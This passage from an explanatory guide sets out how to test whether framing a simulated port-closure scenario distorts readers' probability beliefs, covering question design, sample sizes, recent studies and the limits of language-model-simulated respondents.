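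| Repeat the condition | Language models often dropped limits from summaries, but the remedy is untested |

A developer with little time should start by putting the condition in the same sentence as the result and giving a separate forecast. Including the condition has no direct experimental support, but it adds only a few words and can hardly do harm. The separate forecast has some support and gives the councillor a number to use instead of the 80%. Running a second prompt takes more work, but the city should insist on it before spending money based on the result.

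## Testing whether a framing changes what readers believe

Much of the advice about wording a simulation is untested, but a developer can test it fairly cheaply by showing people a report and asking them for probabilities. Asking "Was this a forecast?" isn't enough to find out what they believe, since a reader may answer "no" simply because she remembers the words "not a forecast".

### Four questions about belief

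A trial of the port simulation needs these four questions:

1. How likely is the port to close for three months next year?
2. If it closes, how likely are local prices to rise by more than 5%?
3. If it doesn't close, how likely are they to rise by that much?
4. Counting every possible cause, how likely are prices to rise by more than 5% next year?

Suppose the councillor answers 10%, 80%, 5% and 60%. Her first three answers imply that the last should be 12.5%. Solving the same formula for the chance of a closure gives the figure she seems to have used:

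(0.60 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 0.73

She gives the closure a 10% chance when somebody asks about it directly, but she estimates prices as if it had a 73% chance.

A reader can also be consistent and still have taken the wrong idea from the report. The table shows four invented readers.

| Reader | Chance of closure | Price rise if it closes | Price rise if not | Overall chance given | Overall chance implied |
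|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the report | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Forgets the condition | 10% | 80% | 5% | 60% | 12.5% |
| Overrates the closure | 40% | 80% | 5% | 35% | 35% |
| Dismisses the simulation | 10% | 30% | 5% | 8% | 7.5% |

The reader who overestimates the chance of the closure makes no arithmetic mistakes. Her estimate of 40% may come from the scenario, or she may have already believed it because she knows the dockers are unhappy. Researchers can separate these explanations only by comparing readers' average estimate with that of a control group of people randomly chosen not to read the scenario.

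The order of the questions matters too. A question about the chance of a closure reminds readers that the port may stay open, which could correct the mistake the trial is meant to detect. It is safer to ask for the overall chance first, on its own page, and prevent readers from going back to change their answer.

Every group should also answer in the same format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds of "1 in X". Such a gap is much less likely with the port's 10%, but it could easily appear in a test of a rare disaster.

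Asking readers how "plausible" a scenario is doesn't solve the problem, because many would probably treat the question as a vague one about probability. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025), 264 people studied diagrams of what drives Covid deaths and house prices, then gave a high and a low figure for each. The high figures were similar whether people were asked for "probable" or "plausible" values, and more extreme when they were asked for "surprising" ones.

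In a survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for nearly the full set of beliefs. They collected overall forecasts for the US economy, forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and each person's probabilities for the three scenarios. The answers showed that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Overall forecasts alone couldn't have shown why the experts disagreed.

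*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that economists gave a 47% chance that the moderate scenario would "most closely match" the world in 2030. But a world can be closest to that scenario without containing most of what it describes. Similarly, if a survey asked whether next year would be most like no closure, a two-week closure or a three-month closure, a ten-week closure would count as three months. Trials should ask about an event with a clear boundary, such as a closure of at least 90 days.

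### How professional readers used the Bank of England's scenarios

In April 2026, the Bank of England published scenarios A, B and C without a central forecast. It then surveyed professionals in the interest-rate markets. The June edition of its *Market Participants Survey results* (2026) covers 88 firms, which replied between 3 and 5 June. The Bank asked what interest rate they would consider most likely at the end of 2026 if they knew that events would follow each scenario in turn, and what rate they considered most likely without that assumption.

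| Assumption | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A is certain | 3.75% | 3.50% to 3.75% |
| Scenario B is certain | 4.00% | 3.75% to 4.00% |
| Scenario C is certain | 4.50% | 4.25% to 4.75% |
| None | 3.75% | 3.75% to 4.00% |

The firms also gave a probability for each possible rate in December. On average they put 38.3% on 3.75%, 30.8% on 4.00%, 17.1% on 4.25% and less on other rates. The probability-weighted mean is about 3.92%, if we count the open-ended answers at the two extremes as 3.00% and 4.75%. If the firms had treated the three scenarios as equally likely, we might have expected something closer to 4.08%, the average of 3.75%, 4.00% and 4.50%.

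These readers don't seem to have mistaken the severe scenario for a forecast either. They gave rates of 4.50% or more only a 4.6% chance, although half of them thought rates that high would be most likely in scenario C. If such rates had about an even chance in C, C itself could have had at most about a 9% chance. This rough calculation suggests that the readers separated what would happen in C from how likely C was.

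The averages limit how much we can conclude. Suppose a trader gives A an 80% chance and C a 20% chance, and expects a rate of 3.75% in A and 4.50% in C. Her most likely rate is 3.75%, the same as if she had never heard of C, but her mean is 3.90%. A median of such most likely rates can hide a lot of concern about C. The 4.08% has a similar weakness because it averages medians of most likely rates, which may differ from the mean rate in each scenario. The firms may also have considered futures outside all three scenarios. For example, they gave a 9.3% chance to rates below 3.75%.

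Although 3.75% was the most likely single rate, the firms' probabilities implied a chance of about 52% that the rate would be higher. A survey that asked only for the most likely rate would have missed this. The firms understood the difference between a most likely value and a probability. When the Bank of England asked them why market prices pointed to higher rates than the median in its April survey, they gave the most weight, 32%, to risks that were greater on one side than the other.

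The survey can't show whether the scenarios changed anyone's mind, because it had no control group. The closest substitute is the April survey, which closed about two weeks before the scenarios came out. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms pivot from cuts to active hold in latest BoE poll* (2026) reports that the April median for the end of the year was also 3.75%. The figure was the same in July, according to the Bank of England's July *Market Participants Survey results* (2026). But firms mostly answer in steps of a quarter point, so the median can stay the same when opinions change, and news about energy could have offset any effect of the scenarios. The Bank could have learned much more by adding one question in June that asked for the probability of A, B, C and none of them.

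These readers also trade or analyse interest rates for a living. Their answers are encouraging about experts reading in their own field, but they provide little evidence of how a councillor would read about a port.

### What recent trials measured

Researchers have started to run trials of AI-written scenarios, but no trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have both asked readers all four questions and compared their answers with those of people who read no scenario. The trials come close in different ways, and researchers can learn from them when designing a better one.

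In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the treatment group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. In another, with 894 people, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The control groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

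Writing the stories made the risks feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) compared with reading the expert's story, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with the unrelated writing. The effect looked more than twice as large when the control group did unrelated writing, so a report on such a trial has to state which comparison it uses.

The questions were about closeness and policy, so the results don't show whether people thought the events were more likely. One participant said the exercise revealed "how big a threat this is". She could have meant that an attack was more likely than she had thought, or that it would do more damage. Researchers could distinguish these only by asking separately about the condition and its consequences. Some people also found the stories hard to believe, which was the most common complaint in the satellite experiment.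 A vivid scenario could therefore lower a reader's estimate, so a trial should be able to detect a change in either direction.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, measured how likely readers thought a scenario was. They gave American parents a good and a bad climate future for 2050. Some parents read them as a plain report, and others as letters written by a language model in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own grown-up child. Compared with the report, the stranger's letters lowered the rated likelihood of the good future by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and the child's letters lowered it by 0.30. Neither clearly changed the rated likelihood of the bad future, and neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

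This result is surprising because imagining an event usually makes it seem more likely. But every parent read both futures in some form, so the trial compares two ways of presenting scenarios and can't measure the effect of reading scenarios compared with reading none. Answers on a seven-point scale also can't show whether a parent's beliefs imply consistent probabilities.

The smallest of these studies is the closest to what a developer needs. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a pilot in which 42 people estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China on AI. About half first imagined being a US president whose advisers recommend a military strike because China's AI has begun to improve itself. Their estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the other group's. But if the estimates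 have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of two groups of 21 has a margin of error of about 15 points on each question. The post reports a combined p-value of 0.040 for the four questions and rightly calls for larger experiments. The pilot also didn't measure how likely participants thought the crisis itself was.

Another design isolates the effect of a story more cleanly. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), some participants judge which of two suspects is guilty, while others judge which of two urns a series of balls came from. In both tasks, each clue has a 45% chance of favouring the truth, a 30% chance of favouring the alternative and a 25% chance of being uninformative. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 60% after one clue for a suspect, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60, and to 69% after two. Researchers can compare each answer with the correct one, and a difference between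 the tasks suggests that the story affected people's judgments. The researchers also used three earlier studies to find a version of the story that didn't favour either suspect.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment in which people read forecasts that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date barely affected how worried they were.

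### An invented trial

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,600 people to four groups of 400. Everyone gets the same fact sheet, which lists the insurer's 10% chance of a port closure, the chance of a price rise if the port closes (80%) and if it doesn't (5%), and the location of the cold store. The control group then reads an article of similar length about the port's history. The second group reads a vivid account of the simulated closure. The third reads the same account under the words "This is a simulation, not a forecast", and the fourth reads a version with "if the port closes for three months" in every sentence.

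The shared facts matter because a scenario can change a belief for a good reason. If only the scenario groups learned about the cold store, they would be right to give higher answers than the control group. The researchers should also tell everyone that they picked the closure at random from a list of possible events, so that nobody takes the choice as a hint that a closure is likely.

All four groups then estimate the overall chance of a price rise. The standard deviation is 25 points in each group, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is

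25 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 1.77

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 1.77, or about 3.5 points, on either side.

| Group | Mean answer | Difference from control | Difference from plain scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 15% | | |
| Plain scenario | 35% | +20 (16.5 to 23.5) | |
| Scenario with disclaimer | 33% | +18 (14.5 to 21.5) | −2 (−5.5 to 1.5) |
| Condition in every sentence | 20% | +5 (1.5 to 8.5) | −15 (−18.5 to −11.5) |

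The scenario raised the average estimate by 20 points without adding any relevant facts. Stating the condition in every sentence removed three quarters of that increase. The disclaimer may have lowered estimates by as much as 5.5 points or raised them slightly, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit. But the disclaimer isn't enough, since people who saw it still gave much higher estimates than the control group.

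The correct answer from the fact sheet is 12.5%, but even the control group averaged 15%. Some people round their answers or combine probabilities badly whatever they have read, so the researchers should compare the answers of readers who saw a framing with the control group's answers as well as with the correct one.

An average can also hide two kinds of readers. If a third of the plain-scenario group answered 80% and everyone else answered 12.5%, the average would be 35%, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. A developer would want to know this, because most readers would need no help and the rest would need a lot. A chart of all the answers would show the split.

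The other three questions help to choose a remedy. If people in the plain-scenario group put the chance of a closure near 10% but the chance of a price rise at 35%, they are ignoring the condition that the port closes, and better wording may be enough. If they put the chance of a closure at 40%, the story has made the closure seem likely, and they may need a stronger reason to believe the insurer's figure, such as how often similar ports have closed. The researchers should calculate the implied answer for each person before averaging, because multiplying the group's average answers can give a different result.

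### How many people a trial needs

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose the developer would change the wording for a 5-point improvement. The usual formula for the size of each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 392

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points.

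Showing that a disclaimer makes practically no difference takes more people. A result that is "not significant" isn't enough, since a small trial will produce one even when the disclaimer works. The researchers have to decide in advance what counts as practically nothing, for example anything between −3 and 3 points, and then show that the whole 90% interval fits inside those limits. If the true difference is zero, each group needs

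2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,190

With groups of that size, the 90% interval extends about 1.7 points on either side of the measured difference, so that difference has to be smaller than about 1.3 points. The second number in the formula is 1.282 instead of 0.84 because the interval could cross the limit at either end. If the disclaimer really lowered estimates by 1 point, each group would need about 1,930 people.

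| Aim, with 80% power | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point difference | 98 |
| Detect a 5-point difference | 392 |
| Detect a 2-point difference | 2,450 |
| Show equivalence within 3 points, if the true difference is zero | 1,190 |

These figures assume a standard deviation of 25, which a small pilot can check. They are consistent with a real study, for which Ashkinaze and colleagues planned 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, or 5.75 points here.

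The wording experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues shows why a claim that two wordings are equivalent needs its own test. They concluded that people interpret "plausible" and "probable" similarly, partly because several comparisons found no significant difference. But they chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a small one. And for house prices, "plausible" produced a significantly wider range of estimates than "probable".

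Participants received £3 for about 20 minutes. At that rate, the hypothetical trial would cost £4,800 before fees. A developer who can afford only 200 people could still compare two versions and detect a 10-point difference. This is a good first test because a framing that matters should have a fairly large effect.

### Keeping the useful result

A framing can bring down the overall estimate by persuading people to ignore the simulation. Suppose a fifth group reads a warning that simulations like this are usually worthless. They keep the chance of a closure at 10%, but lower the chance of a price rise during one from 80% to 30%. Their overall estimate should then be

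0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 7.5%

Readers given this warning would miss the most useful finding, that a closure would probably push up prices. Researchers who looked only at the overall estimate wouldn't see this, and the warning would seem to have worked. If the 80% deserves trust, a good framing should lower the overall estimate while keeping readers' answer about prices about as high as in the control group, say within 5 points.

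The researchers can also ask readers what would happen to food if the port closed, and why. A reader who mentions the cold store has learned something a planner could use. If the framing that leads readers to the best probability estimates also leaves fewer of them able to explain the effect on food, the developer has to decide which matters more.

### Adding a decision

People sometimes give sensible probabilities and then make decisions that don't match them, so a trial should also ask readers to make a choice. The port's three plans would work well for this, because the standby trucks have the lowest expected cost if the chance of a closure is 10%. Each reader would see the same costs and recommend one of the plans.

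If many more people choose the cold store after reading the scenario than in the control group, the framing has led some readers to an option that costs the city an expected $3 million more than the trucks. Some people might prefer the cold store because they dislike the risk of an expensive closure, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups, so the researchers can attribute a difference between groups to what people read.

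A framing can also make readers' probability estimates less accurate while improving their choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, scenarios led people to choose more robust strategies for managing a fishery. If that happened with the port, a developer might accept slightly inflated estimates in return for better plans. A trial would have to measure both estimates and choices to detect that tradeoff.

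### Testing again after some weeks

In the trials of AI-written futures, people answered questions right after reading or writing the text, but a councillor may vote on a budget a month after reading a report. By then she could remember the scenario's empty shelves but forget the condition they depended on. Some framings may seem equally good on the first day but differ later.

A second survey four weeks later, with the same questions but without the report, can test whether any change in belief lasts. Some participants will drop out, and if 30% do, the researchers need to start with 560 people in each group to finish with 392. They should also check whether dropout rates differ between groups, and whether people who return answered the first survey similarly to those who don't.

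### Testing a retelling

Many people will hear about the simulation only from someone else. To test what they would hear, the researchers can ask each participant to summarise the report in two sentences for a colleague. Assistants who don't know which version the participant read then record whether the summary mentions the condition. If the condition appears in 70% of summaries of one version and 90% of the other, about 60 summaries of each are enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90% would take about 200 of each.

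In a stricter test, a new reader who hasn't seen the report reads each summary and answers the four questions. This measures how the report affects people who never read it, and a framing that only works on careful readers will do badly. The developer should also include summaries written by language models, since many real readers will rely on such summaries.

### Keeping the comparison fair

People who guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who sees a large disclaimer and is then asked whether she expects a closure can easily guess the study's purpose. Each person should therefore see only one version, under a neutral title, with questions about a few other events mixed in. Powdthavee and colleagues called their study "Perspectives on Future Scenarios" to avoid mentioning climate. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the expert's story partly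 because people who read it could guess the subject just as easily as people who wrote their own. Asking everyone at the end what they thought the study was testing also helps.

Dropouts can distort results more than guessing does. Powdthavee and colleagues removed the 32% of parents who hadn't opened both futures, which left 659 in the report group, 515 who read the stranger's letters and 480 who read the child's. If the groups started out equal, this removed about 18% of the first group, 36% of the second and 41% of the third, so the remaining groups may differ because of who kept reading. For example, parents who gave up on the letters might have been less interested in climate change, which could partly explain the drop in how likely parents thought the good future was. A safer analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, even if they stopped reading, and separately reports the result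 for those who read everything.

The researchers had announced that exclusion in advance, so preregistration doesn't prevent every problem. Preregistering a study means publishing the main question, the comparisons, the sample size and the rules for excluding people before collecting any data. This does stop researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the best one. Four groups allow six comparisons, and if no framing had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would look significant could be as high as 30%. The port researchers might name a single main comparison, between the plain scenario and the version with the condition in every sentence, and label everything else exploratory. The likelihood result in the letters study was exploratory in this sense, which is another reason to wait for a second trial before relying on it.

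The test should also use the report's actual text, not a shortened version. *Can narrative-based scenarios support quantitative judgmental forecasting?* (2025) finds little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in forecasts, and suggests that this may be because experiments used shortened scenarios that the forecasters hadn't helped to develop. A developer can't assume that a result from testing one paragraph will hold for a ten-page report.

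### Testing on the people who will use it

Online volunteers are convenient, but they may read a scenario differently from a councillor or a hospital manager. Derbyshire and colleagues defend online samples by citing a comparison of 20 survey experiments, which found similar effects in volunteers and in representative samples of the public. That comparison supports using volunteers to study the public, but it doesn't show how experts would respond. In transport workshops run by Phadnis and colleagues, for example, scenarios didn't change experts' confidence overall, whereas earlier experiments with students had found increases or decreases.

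Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. If researchers split 60 port and city officials into two groups of 30, the margin of error is about 12.7 points. Such a trial could confirm the 15-point benefit in the invented example but would probably miss a 5-point benefit.

One solution is to have each official read two scenarios on different subjects, such as a port closure and a power cut, one with each framing. Some people give high probabilities to everything, and comparing each person's two answers removes much of that variation. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error falls to about 6.3 points with the same 60 officials. But an official whose first report states the condition in every sentence may look for it in the second. The researchers should randomise the order of the framings and the subjects, then check whether answers to the first report alone give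 a similar result.

If even fewer officials are available, it is better to interview them. Asking ten people to explain aloud what they think "80% of runs" means can show how they misread it and which sentence caused the misreading, though ten people are too few to establish how common it is. A developer can then fix the sentence and test the new version on a larger public sample.

### Why simulated readers can't replace people

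Developers can't confirm that a framing works by testing it on readers simulated with a language model instead of on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why. It cites a test on 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, and they tended to exaggerate effect sizes.

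False effects are especially harmful here because one of the main purposes of testing is to find out whether a disclaimer does nothing. Suppose a developer tries 100 framings, of which 20 really work. At the rates above, tests on simulated readers would show an effect for about 16 of those 20, and also for about 66 of the 80 that don't work. Only 16 of the 82 framings that passed, or 20%, would really work, so choosing from them would be no better than choosing at random from the original 100. These are the highest rates for each kind of result, and some models will do better, but the developer can't know how much better without testing people.

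Simulated readers are more useful for finding mistakes in a draft. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) presents a method in which language models answer a planned study's questions as different kinds of people. The researchers read the models' reasoning to check whether each question is interpreted as intended. If several simulated people assume that "How likely is a price rise?" asks about a rise during the closure, the researchers should reword the question before paying 1,600 people to answer it. Something the simulation missed may still confuse a real reader.

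Hullman and colleagues also describe ways to combine simulated and human answers. In a simple version, a model predicts how 5,000 people would answer, and 300 of them take part. Suppose the model's average prediction is 30% for all 5,000 and 31% for the 300, whose real average is 36%. The model was 5 points too low for the 300, so the researchers add 5 points to the overall estimate, which becomes 35%. This works if the 300 are a random sample of the 5,000. The method can make an estimate more precise for the same money, but only if the model is good at predicting which people will give high or low answers. If it isn't, the developer gains very little and should spend the money on more human readers.
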